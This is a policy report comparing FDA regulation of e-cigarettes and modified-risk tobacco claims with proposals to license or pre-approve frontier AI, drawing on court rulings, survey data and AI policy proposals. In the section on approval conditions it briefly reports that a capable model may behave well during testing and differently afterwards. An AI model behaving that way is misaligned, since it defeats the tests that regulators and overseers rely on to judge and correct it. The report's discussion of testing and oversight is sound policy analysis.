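General Snus is a Swedish-style tobacco that users place under the lip. Its maker may say that people who use it in place of cigarettes have a lower risk of six diseases: lung cancer, mouth cancer, emphysema, chronic bronchitis, heart disease and stroke. In November 2024, the FDA renewed the modified risk orders that allow this claim, the first time it had renewed any such order, according to NACS's *FDA Renews Authorization for Eight General Snus Products* (2024). The new orders run for eight years.

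The ZYN claim is identical apart from the brand name, but the evidence behind it is less direct. HCPLive (2026) reported that the FDA relied mainly on studies of Swedish snus users because long-term data on pouches are limited. Pouches resemble snus in how people use them and how much nicotine they deliver. The inference from snus to pouches is strong for lung disease, since pouches put no smoke into the lungs, but for heart disease it depends more on the two products being alike.

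Philip Morris International's IQOS heats tobacco without burning it. The FDA lets the company claim that switching completely from cigarettes to IQOS can significantly reduce exposure to harmful chemicals, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Renews Modified Status for IQOS Products*. Under the five-year cap, the 2020 orders should have ended by July 2025, nine months before the renewal. They may have stayed in force because federal law generally extends a license while an agency considers a timely renewal request.

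The Copenhagen order covers only a claim about lung cancer. Tobacco Reporter's *Modified-Risk Orders for Copenhagen Snuff* explains that the FDA found the claim accurate and judged that harm from non-users taking up snuff was unlikely to cancel out the benefit.

VLN cigarettes, made by 22nd Century Group, burn like other cigarettes but contain very little nicotine. The company may use claims such as “95% less nicotine” and “Helps reduce your nicotine consumption”, but must add “Helps you smoke less” whenever it uses them, according to the FDA's *22nd Century Group Inc. Modified Risk Tobacco Product (MRTP) Applications*. The FDA also recommended, but did not require, a statement that less nicotine “does NOT mean safer”. The agency accepted the company's renewal applications for scientific review on 12 May 2026. The FDA says the current orders expire in December, and its August list showed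 no renewal.

These orders cover 36 products, none of them e-cigarettes. Philip Morris International, which owns Swedish Match, holds the orders for 33. The orders are hard to defend as a guide for smokers, because 22nd Century can promote a combustible cigarette with an FDA-authorized claim, while Juul cannot advertise the FDA's own estimate that its tobacco-flavored pods carry about 2 percent of a cigarette's lifetime cancer risk.

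The FDA's list does not show whether any e-cigarette maker has applied and failed, but none has succeeded, probably in part because researchers have followed snus users for decades and e-cigarette users for a much shorter time. An exposure order would avoid that problem, but a company would still have to show that advertising the claim would not attract too many teenagers.

### Nicopure v. FDA

The e-cigarette company Nicopure Labs and a trade coalition argued that this system violated the First Amendment, which protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech. They wanted to make claims such as "safer than cigarettes" or "no tar" without asking the FDA first. On 10 December 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them for two independent reasons (Pillard, 2019, *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food & Drug Administration*).

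One was that the FDA may use a seller's words as evidence of what a product is for. A copper bracelet, for example, is jewelry unless someone sells it as a cure for arthritis. In 2004 the same court had let the FDA treat saw palmetto, a plant extract sold as a dietary supplement, as an unapproved drug because its maker claimed that it treated a disease. By the same logic, selling an e-cigarette as safer without an FDA order is illegal, and the First Amendment does not protect speech that proposes an illegal sale.

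The companies objected that the FDA was regulating the message, since the same e-cigarette would be legal without that message. Pillard answered that the same was true of saw palmetto. She was right about the precedent, but her reasoning has no obvious limit, because Congress could require advance approval of almost any claim by defining a product category around it.

For her other reason, she assumed that the law did restrict speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* test, a limit on truthful advertising must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary, which courts interpret as requiring a reasonable fit. The companies conceded that the government's interest was substantial but argued that milder measures would have worked.

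The companies proposed disclaimers, but Pillard replied that Congress had considered and rejected them, citing a Federal Trade Commission study in which consumers misunderstood comparative tobacco advertisements even with explanatory notes. The companies also suggested that the FDA could act against false claims after they appeared. That would have left the agency to test countless liquids for countless substances while people who believed the claims became addicted. Pillard added that even an accurate statement can mislead. Buyers may assume that a liquid advertised as free of one chemical is safe overall, when it may contain formaldehyde.

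She concluded that the Act withholds only claims found on review to be misleading. The trial judge had been more candid, calling the rule a "clear restriction on truthful and non-misleading speech", as Washington Legal Foundation's *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. FDA* (2019) points out. The foundation had filed a brief for the companies, but the statute supports the trial judge's description, because a claim can be accurate and still fail the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true claim persuades 3,000 more smokers to switch, each gaining two years of healthy life, and attracts 7,000 more young users, each losing one. The population would lose 1,000 years of healthy life overall, and the FDA could refuse the claim even if every reader understood it.

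Pillard answered, using an argument from another appeals court, that a claim that draws in new users may misrepresent the product's benefit to public health. This is a strained reading of an advertisement that tells smokers about their own risk. Refusing such a claim may be good health policy, but it doesn't protect people from deception.

The court also upheld the ban on free samples. The companies had argued that a sample conveys information about flavor and performance. Pillard replied that by this reasoning every sale would count as speech. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, called the companies' argument about samples “a bit of a stretch”.

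### The case for advance approval and the case against

The best argument for the separate route is the industry's record. Congress found that many smokers believed "light" and "low tar" cigarettes caused fewer health problems, and that this belief reduced their motivation to quit. Buyers could not check the claims, and the companies knew far more than buyers did. In 2016, the FDA also found that some e-cigarette labels misstated how much nicotine the liquid contained. In a brief in the *Nicopure* case, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups accused e-cigarette companies of exaggerating the evidence of benefit and ignoring risks, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019).

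Critics reply that saying nothing about relative risk also misleads people. A smoker who thinks vaping is as dangerous as smoking has no health reason to switch, and the companies with the strongest motive to correct the mistake are not allowed to. At a September 2026 conference, Cliff Douglas, a veteran of US tobacco control, called for stronger communication about relative risk (2Firsts, *Cliff Douglas*, 2026). The route has also been slow. Congress created it in 2009, and the FDA granted the first order ten years later.

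The FDA has sometimes confused risk to a user with risk to the population. The companies in *Nicopure* cited a report by Public Health England, then the English public-health agency, which estimated that vaping does an individual about 5 percent as much harm as smoking. The FDA found the report inconclusive, partly because its data did not cover effects on the population. Those effects are irrelevant to whether a smoker who switches is better off, though the FDA also had other criticisms of the report.

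An exception in the Act adds to the unfairness by letting makers of smokeless tobacco, but not e-cigarette makers, call their products "smoke-free" without an order, although neither product burns. Pillard defended this by arguing that the term had long distinguished chewing tobacco from tobacco for smoking, and that people who inhale an aerosol might take "smoke-free" to mean the product won't harm their lungs. The second point is reasonable, but a consumer test could show whether people read the term that way.

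On balance, the history justifies checking in advance whether claims are accurate and how people understand them. It gives much weaker support for forbidding a company to repeat what the government has already told the public. For example, when FDA (2026) announced the ZYN orders, it stated that switching completely from cigarettes to authorized pouches may reduce exposure to many harmful chemicals, but the maker of another authorized pouch would need its own order to print that sentence on the can.

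### One decision or two

Under drug law, the FDA approves a medicine and its labeling together, and refuses approval without substantial evidence that the medicine has the effects stated on its label. Tobacco law lets a company file a single application to sell a product and make claims about its risk, but still requires separate findings. In practice, the FDA has authorized the claim much later than the sale. The gap was almost four years for General Snus, two years for VLN and 17 months for ZYN. During those periods, the makers could not tell smokers the main reason to switch.

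Deciding on sales and risk claims separately has advantages. A weak or disputed claim doesn't keep a useful product off the market, and the FDA can see who buys the product before deciding whether to let the maker advertise it as less harmful. That advertising may also change who buys the product, so the benefits that justified the sale may no longer outweigh the harms. If the FDA made both decisions at once, it would have to predict the effects of the sale and the claim before anyone had bought the product.

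Congress could let the FDA approve a plain sentence comparing a product with cigarettes when it authorizes the product for sale, and require a second decision only for more ambitious claims, such as those naming diseases. The FDA would write the sentence from findings it had already made and test it on consumers, and each maker of an authorized product could then use it. If teenage use rose, the FDA could withdraw the sentence but leave the product on sale for smokers who had already switched.

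## Judging whether the regime protected public health

By 2025 the share of US high school students who vaped had fallen by about three-quarters from its 2019 peak, and fewer than one adult in ten still smoked. Premarket approval probably accounts for only a small part of this progress. Most of the drop in youth vaping came before the FDA had refused many products, and the agency had never approved most of the e-cigarettes Americans were buying.

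### What to measure, and against what

A fair judgment has to cover at least how many young people vape, how many adults smoke, how many smokers switch completely, how safe the products are, and what share of sales is legal. It also has to compare each of these with what would have happened under a different policy. That is difficult because the approval requirement took effect in every state on the same day, leaving none for comparison. The answer also depends on the alternative policy. The present system might lead to less teenage vaping than having no approval requirement, but more than a requirement the FDA had enforced from the start.

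The regime has a poor record on legality, since more than two-thirds of e-cigarette sales in ordinary shops were still illegal in December 2025. This also makes safety hard to judge, because the FDA has estimated the health risks of the products it authorized but not of most of the products people use. Researchers would have to compare emissions and injuries from authorized and unauthorized devices to settle the question.

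### Youth vaping since 2011

The National Youth Tobacco Survey asks students in grades 6 to 12 whether they used each product in the previous 30 days. The figures below come from Altria Client Services' *Trends in Tobacco and Nicotine Product Use* (2026). Altria sells cigarettes and e-cigarettes, but it took the numbers from government reports and public survey data. Its 2025 figures match those in the FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)*.

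| Year | High school students who vaped | Middle school students who vaped |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2015 | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| 2017 | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 10.5% |
| 2021 | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 14.1% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The survey changed its questions about e-cigarettes in 2014, 2015 and 2019. In 2019 it began naming Juul as an example, which may have led some students to report use they would previously have left out. This could explain part of the increase after 2017, but Juul's sales were growing rapidly at the time and most of the increase was probably real.

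*Tobacco product use among middle and high school students* (Park-Lee, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) found that vaping among all students fell by an average of 18.1 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. The decline may be slowing. *Nicotine and tobacco product use among US middle and high school students* found that the change in vaping among high school students between 2024 and 2025 was too small to distinguish from no change. About 1.4 million students still vaped in 2025, and 27.5 percent of them did so every day.

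### Why youth vaping fell

The FDA's refusals cannot explain most of the decline in high school vaping. The rate fell by 20.4 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, and 16.2 points of that drop had occurred by the 2021 survey. The FDA issued its first mass denial in August 2021, after researchers had finished that year's survey.

The products students were using in 2025 suggest that refusals did not contribute more after 2021. Of those who vaped, 64.1 percent had used Geek Bar, an unauthorized brand. Fruit was the most popular flavor, although the FDA did not authorize any fruit-flavored e-cigarette until Glas's pods in 2026. Geek Bar was the usual brand of about 1.5 percent of young vapers in 2024 and 49.2 percent a year later. When a new illegal brand can spread that quickly, refusing or seizing an old one is unlikely to change how many teenagers vape.

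Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in December 2019, so the timing fits better. Most high school students were already too young to buy e-cigarettes, but the change covered 18-year-old classmates who could have bought for them. Its effect is hard to isolate because it reached every state that had not already raised the age at the same time. Age limits can also have side effects. *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people*, a systematic review, describes research by the economist Abigail Friedman on earlier state laws against selling e-cigarettes to minors. She found that use of tobacco products that burn rose by 0.9 percentage points among 12- to 17-year-olds in states with these laws, relative to states without them.

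From the summer of 2019 to early 2020, hospitals admitted people with severe lung injuries linked to vaping, and the pandemic then closed schools. *Trends in exclusive and dual cigarette and electronic cigarette use* lists both events, along with public-health measures, among the influences on the decline. The lung injuries probably frightened some teenagers away from vaping, and closed schools gave them fewer chances to share devices. The partial rebound in 2022 fits the pandemic explanation. But by 2023 high school vaping had fallen below its 2021 level even though schools were open, so neither event explains why it has stayed so low.

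Teenagers also lost interest in nicotine generally. The share of high school students using any nicotine product fell from 31.4 percent in 2019 to 12.5 percent in 2023, according to *Changing patterns of nicotine product use and nicotine dependence*. Their smoking rate had been falling since long before the FDA regulated e-cigarettes, from 15.8 percent in 2011 to 1.8 percent in 2025. Changing fashion or education campaigns could explain such a broad decline. Truth Initiative's *New Federal Study Highlights Progress on Youth E-Cigarette Use* (2026) credits such campaigns, including its own, while the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* credits the agency's "The Real Cost" advertisements and its enforcement, so both organizations are assessing their own work. Most likely, the two shocks started the decline, a wider loss of interest sustained it, and the age limit and the FDA's actions helped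 somewhat.

### Adult smoking and switching

In 1965, 42.4 percent of American adults smoked. The rate fell to 11.6 percent in 2022, 9.9 percent in 2024 and 9.1 percent in 2025, according to *Notes from the Field* (Arrazola, Husten and colleagues) and *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (Richardson, 2026). Adult vaping rose more slowly and has leveled off. The CDC's *Cigarette Smoking and Electronic Cigarette Use* reports a rate of 6.7 percent, close to the 6.5 percent in 2023.

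The age groups show more than the totals. These are the percentages of adults who used only cigarettes or only e-cigarettes, from Arrazola and colleagues:

| Age | Only smoked, 2017 | Only smoked, 2023 | Only vaped, 2017 | Only vaped, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 10.3 |
| 25–44 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| 45–64 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 65 and over | 7.2 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
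| All adults | 10.8 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

Smoking fell most where vaping rose most, which suggests that e-cigarettes replaced cigarettes for many people. This does not prove it, because the survey sample is different each year and the methods changed in 2019. Vaping also seems to have attracted young adults who would not have smoked. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of 18- to 24-year-olds who only smoked fell by about 1.6 million, while the number who only vaped rose by 2.3 million.

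People who have quit smoking provide better evidence of switching. About 2.9 million adults quit in the year before a 2022 survey. *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes* reports that 26 percent of them used e-cigarettes alone and another 41 percent combined them with another method. Some of these people would have quit without e-cigarettes. Trials cited by R Street Institute suggest that 8 to 11 of every 100 smokers quit with e-cigarettes, compared with 6 who use patches or gum. If those rates apply here, a quarter to just under half of these successes were due to e-cigarettes, which would be roughly 500,000 to 900,000 people in a year.

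The benefit to smokers who switched to e-cigarettes was substantial, but FDA approval did little to produce it. In 2022 the only authorized e-cigarettes were tobacco-flavored, and most of the market consisted of products that the FDA had refused, had not yet decided on, or had never received an application for. Smokers who switched benefited mostly because the FDA failed to remove unauthorized products.

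### Flavor restrictions and cigarette sales

State and local bans on flavored e-cigarettes are the best evidence of what would have happened if the FDA had fully enforced its refusals, because researchers can compare places that adopted bans with places that did not.

*E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2026) matched these laws to shops' sales records from January 2018 to March 2023. It covered 15 state and 279 local restrictions, according to Reason's *Sales Data Indicate That Restrictions on Flavored Vaping Products Encourage Smoking*. For every 0.7-milliliter pod that a restriction kept shops from selling, they sold 11 to 15 more cigarettes. Some of the increase was in brands popular with underage smokers.

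On those figures, a restriction improves health only if one pod does more harm than 11 to 15 cigarettes. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) reports that experts in a survey estimated, on average, that vaping is 37 percent as harmful as smoking. At that rate, a restriction would improve health only if a pod lasted a vaper longer than 30 to 41 cigarettes last a smoker. However, the sales records leave out vape shops and websites, so some customers who seemed to stop vaping may have started buying there instead. The records also don't show who bought the extra cigarettes.

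Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Canada, where provincial flavor restrictions raised cigarette sales by 9.6 percent. Canada already banned menthol cigarettes and required plain packaging, so strict tobacco laws do not seem to prevent the shift to cigarettes. But the study covers only nine provinces and uses wholesale shipments, which vary widely from month to month. Two of its three researchers also worked on the American study.

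*State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used survey data instead of sales data to compare six states that restricted flavors with states that did not. Between 2019 and 2023, vaping among high school students fell 10.1 percentage points in the states with restrictions, from 24.1 to 14.0 percent, and 7.4 points in the others, from 24.6 to 17.2 percent. The laws' estimated effect is the difference between the two declines, 2.7 points, which is about a quarter of the decline in the states with restrictions and was not statistically significant.

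Smoking among 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 6.7 to 3.8 percent in the states with restrictions and from 12.1 to 6.3 percent elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the 2023 rate in the states with restrictions was 3.2 percentage points higher than it would have been without them. But the proportional declines were similar, at 43 and 48 percent, and the researchers acknowledge that the states with restrictions had less room for a decline because they started with so few young smokers. The restrictions also began at the same time as the pandemic, which may have affected the two groups of states differently.

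By contrast, a study published in April 2026 found that smoking did not increase among students after local bans on flavored tobacco. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analyzed surveys of more than 2.8 million California students and found that 6.2 percent vaped in places with a ban, compared with 7.7 percent elsewhere. The largest declines came four years after a ban began (UC San Diego, 2026). The study did not cover adults, and towns that pass such bans may differ from their neighbors in other ways.

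These findings conflict less than they appear to. Cheng and colleagues found that youth smoking was 1.8 points higher than expected in 2021, but by 2023 the gap had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. The California result is consistent with that, and the extra cigarettes in the sales records may have gone mainly to young adults. Young adults also account for most of the benefit. *State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults* (Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) followed people who had never vaped and found that bans roughly halved the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who started, but made no detectable difference among adolescents. Full enforcement of the FDA's refusals would therefore probably have reduced vaping and caused some additional smoking, with much of both effects among adults.

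### Three verdicts

Public-health groups believe that Congress was right to require review before sale and that the government undermined the law by delaying and then failing to enforce it. In May 2026, Richardson, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, said that this failure had "real, and significant public health consequences" and that the government had taken no substantive action against illegal products since the previous summer. In November her organization asked Congress to investigate the administration for, among other things, allowing Geek Bar into the country. The complaint about delay fits the years before 2019, when youth vaping rose sharply while unreviewed products stayed on sale. The biggest problem for this view is that cigarette sales rose where flavor restrictions took effect. If enforcement sends some vapers back to smoking, stricter enforcement from the start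 could have led to more smoking deaths even as it protected teenagers.

Advocates of harm reduction say the regime protected cigarettes. Cliff Douglas described a market where cigarettes are easy to buy while safer products face long and uncertain waits, 2Firsts reported. R Street Institute notes that about two-thirds of smokers want to quit but fewer than 10 percent succeed, and argues that they need legal alternatives that vary in price, feel and nicotine delivery. But the number of exclusive smokers fell by 6.8 million between 2017 and 2023, and smoking nearly disappeared among young adults, which is hard to reconcile with effective protection of cigarettes. The advocates can reply that smoking would have fallen faster with more legal choices, especially among people over 65, whose smoking rate hardly changed.

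The large manufacturers defend the statute and accuse the FDA of disobeying it. In their Texas lawsuit, Altria's subsidiaries argue that the Act requires the agency to authorize products that protect public health, and to do so promptly, Reason reported. The FDA routinely misses its 180-day deadline, but meeting it would have given smokers few additional legal alternatives. When the agency cleared most of its backlog in 2025, it mainly rejected applications. Faster decisions would mostly have meant earlier refusals, which would have helped Altria if the refused products had left the shops.

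## What proposals to license or pre-approve frontier AI would require

Since 2023, lawmakers, academics and AI executives have proposed that the US government review frontier AI models roughly as the FDA reviews medicines. The phrase "an FDA for AI" can mean any of four arrangements, which differ in what the government could stop and when.

- Licensing the developer. A company needs a license to build frontier models and can lose it by breaking the conditions. The regulator judges the company's security and procedures, and need not judge each model.
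- Approving a training run. A company needs permission before it trains a particular model.
- Approving a release. A company may train a model and use it internally, but needs permission to offer it to the public.
- Testing without a veto. Outsiders test the model and report what they find, but the company decides whether to release it.

A regulator that approves releases can test the finished model, but by then thieves may have stolen it or the company may have used it internally. Requiring approval for training runs could prevent either, but the regulator would have to decide before the model existed, relying on tests of earlier models and the company's account of its precautions.

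### Where the proposals came from

In 2016, the lawyer Andrew Tutt first circulated "An FDA for Algorithms", an early proposal for a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. The idea drew little political interest until May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models. Both Altman and the senators proposed licensing developers, but the senators also wanted to make testing before release a condition of the license.

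In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. They considered deployment licenses more like those in other risky industries, but possibly inadequate, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. They also thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk warranted, and that licensing would be justified only if models came to threaten public safety on a large scale.

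### The conditions for approval

In *An FDA for AI*, Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the FDA's method would suit AI. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a company must test its product before taking a further step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because they need its permission, and the test results help the regulator decide sensibly. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to be honest, since it will need the same regulator's approval again.

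Carpenter and Ezell then list what makes this possible for medicines and ask whether frontier AI has the same features.

| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | Further training, or new software around a model, can change its risks |
| Companies it can identify | A known sponsor for each drug | The main labs are known, but cheaper training could add many small ones |
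| Tests that measure risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | Few established measures of catastrophic risk |
| Knowledge of which tests took place | Companies register drugs before human trials | Labs may not document or share internal tests |
| Knowledge of what companies are developing | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell through doctors and insurers | Large training runs use a detectable amount of computing power, but small or foreign ones may escape notice |
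| Supporting institutions | Doctors, hospitals and courts | Professional standards and liability rules are at an early stage |

Measuring risk is probably the hardest condition to meet. Drug reviewers can estimate the risk of liver damage by counting cases among thousands of patients, but nobody can use past cases to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Labs instead rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Unlike a drug, a capable model may also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

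The regulator also needs enough staff to check on companies after approval. One study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, their makers had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners and that no comparable workforce oversees AI developers.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not yet exist, but could develop. The FDA began in 1906 with power only to inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. Premarket review followed in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works in 1962. An AI regulator could likewise learn what to measure from registration, incident reports and outside tests before it receives the power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the main weakness of this approach is that the worst harm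 might come before the regulator has learned enough to prevent it.

### Reviewing the model or its uses

Two research institutes have drawn different lessons from the FDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies FDA-style oversight to foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other companies build products on. The AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach fits best when applied to a particular use, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims. It warns of "potentially intractable challenges" in applying the approach to the underlying model, but still sees an advantage in premarket review because it puts the burden of proof on the company.

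Whether regulators should review the model itself or the products built on it depends on the danger. A hospital can test whether an AI tool reads scans accurately, and the maker of the underlying model cannot foresee every such use. But if a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, every product built on it has that ability, and a small company selling a chatbot has neither the access nor the expertise to find it. Reviewing the model therefore makes most sense for a short list of catastrophic risks, with ordinary regulators handling the rest. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approving frontier models, recommends putting the necessary supports in place before requiring approval.

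### From required testing to a federal veto

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and would bar companies from deploying them without taking part in the testing. The bill would require testing but not approval, because a company that took part could release its model regardless of the results. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when a new Congress convenes in January 2027.

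At the time, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was asking Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and their plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update. By June 2026, he wanted a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which outside experts would test each powerful AI model and the government could block or reverse its release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that he had favored disclosure while the risks were too vague to write good rules for, and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had since shown that the danger to cybersecurity was real.

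Anthropic's framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research, Quartz (2026) reported. The financial test exempts small companies, even if they train equally dangerous models. Under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

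Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November. He proposed five elements for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block both releases and internal training.
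- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A waiting period would delay the use of a much stronger model to improve later ones.
- A qualified agency would hold back models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

The blogger Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the combination "something close to a license to train". This describes its effect fairly, since the government could stop a training run. But it may not be approval in the FDA's sense, because Amodei has not settled what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The FDA must refuse a product if its maker has not provided enough evidence. Amodei writes that the government should be able to block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", as quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.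 Read literally, this lets a company go ahead unless the government objects. When tests are inconclusive, as they often will be, the company could release a model that the FDA's rule would keep off the market. A statute would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline.

The waiting period differs from approval because it ends automatically. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He wants to prevent a cycle in which each model quickly builds a better one. In September, he had hoped that slowing down might give an extra year or two to reduce the risks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a published forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about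 four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on one speculative forecast, but the reasoning is sound. A wait would be more useful if outside evaluators used the time to test the new model and could extend the wait.

### The rules already in place

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call (2026) reported. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. After objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, the final order allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land.

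On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

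In June, a bipartisan group of House members released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would license the auditors who check frontier developers, but not the developers themselves. Auditors would assess a developer's compliance and whether its plans for managing catastrophic risk are adequate. In July, members introduced the parts on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

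The European Union has the strongest binding powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks and to notify the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict or recall them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

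| Scheme | Binding? | Could the government stop a release? | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | If enacted | Only if the company avoids testing | No |
| Executive order, June 2026 | No | No | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No | No |
| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | If enacted | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, by restriction or recall | No |

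Only Amodei's proposal comes close to approval regulation. Even without such a system, the US government restricted a model in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable because of a reported vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials improvised it from powers never designed for AI and gave the company no due process. That objection is a good argument for a statute, even to people who dislike licensing, because a government alarmed by a model will look for some way to stop it.

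### The case against licensing

"AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" (Guha et al., 2023) argues that many proposals suffer from regulatory mismatch, meaning that the rule would not prevent the harm that prompted it. If an employer uses AI to screen out older applicants, for example, enforcing discrimination law would help more than licensing the lab that trained the model. The paper also warns that regulatory goals conflict. A rule that keeps model weights secret to stop criminals also stops independent researchers from examining them. These objections apply most strongly to a general license meant to address everything from bias to bioweapons, and less to Anthropic's June framework, which covers four named risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI research.

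In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, including through licensing, will fail because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Licensing could also leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one failure would affect everyone. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. This is convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same tools. It is less convincing for a new pathogen, since vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software patches, or for an accident inside a lab. Even if requiring approval only delayed a dangerous capability by a year, defenders would have that year to prepare.

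Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly address this concern, because they exempt the smaller rivals that costly rules would hurt most. But a company that grew past the thresholds would have to pass tests that today's leading labs had helped design, and an agency short of expertise would probably recruit from those labs. Amodei also called for safeguards against political favoritism, but these address pressure from politicians more than pressure from companies. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by paying evaluators from a common fund and barring them from working for a lab soon after they leave.

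Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have promised comprehensive AI legislation, but Trump could veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch compromise. Such a compromise would be more likely to require disclosure and audits than licensing or pre-approval.

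## Where the e-cigarette experience applies to AI and where it does not

Few writers have compared tobacco regulation with AI, and approval has not been their main interest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) comes closest, using the tobacco industry as a warning about secrecy. Cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on them. The report concludes that AI developers should disclose what they know about risks and that outsiders should check their claims. Bates, in *The Takeaways*, drew six lessons for other countries from the FDA's record on vaping, none of them about AI. Carpenter and Ezell compared AI with medicines. Nobody seems to have examined the FDA's work on e-cigarettes task by task for lessons about AI, so most of the comparisons below are inferences, and others could reasonably draw different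 ones.

### Defining what needs approval

Anthropic's June framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Like a definition based on the source of nicotine, such a threshold is easy to check but does not measure the danger, which comes from what a model can do.

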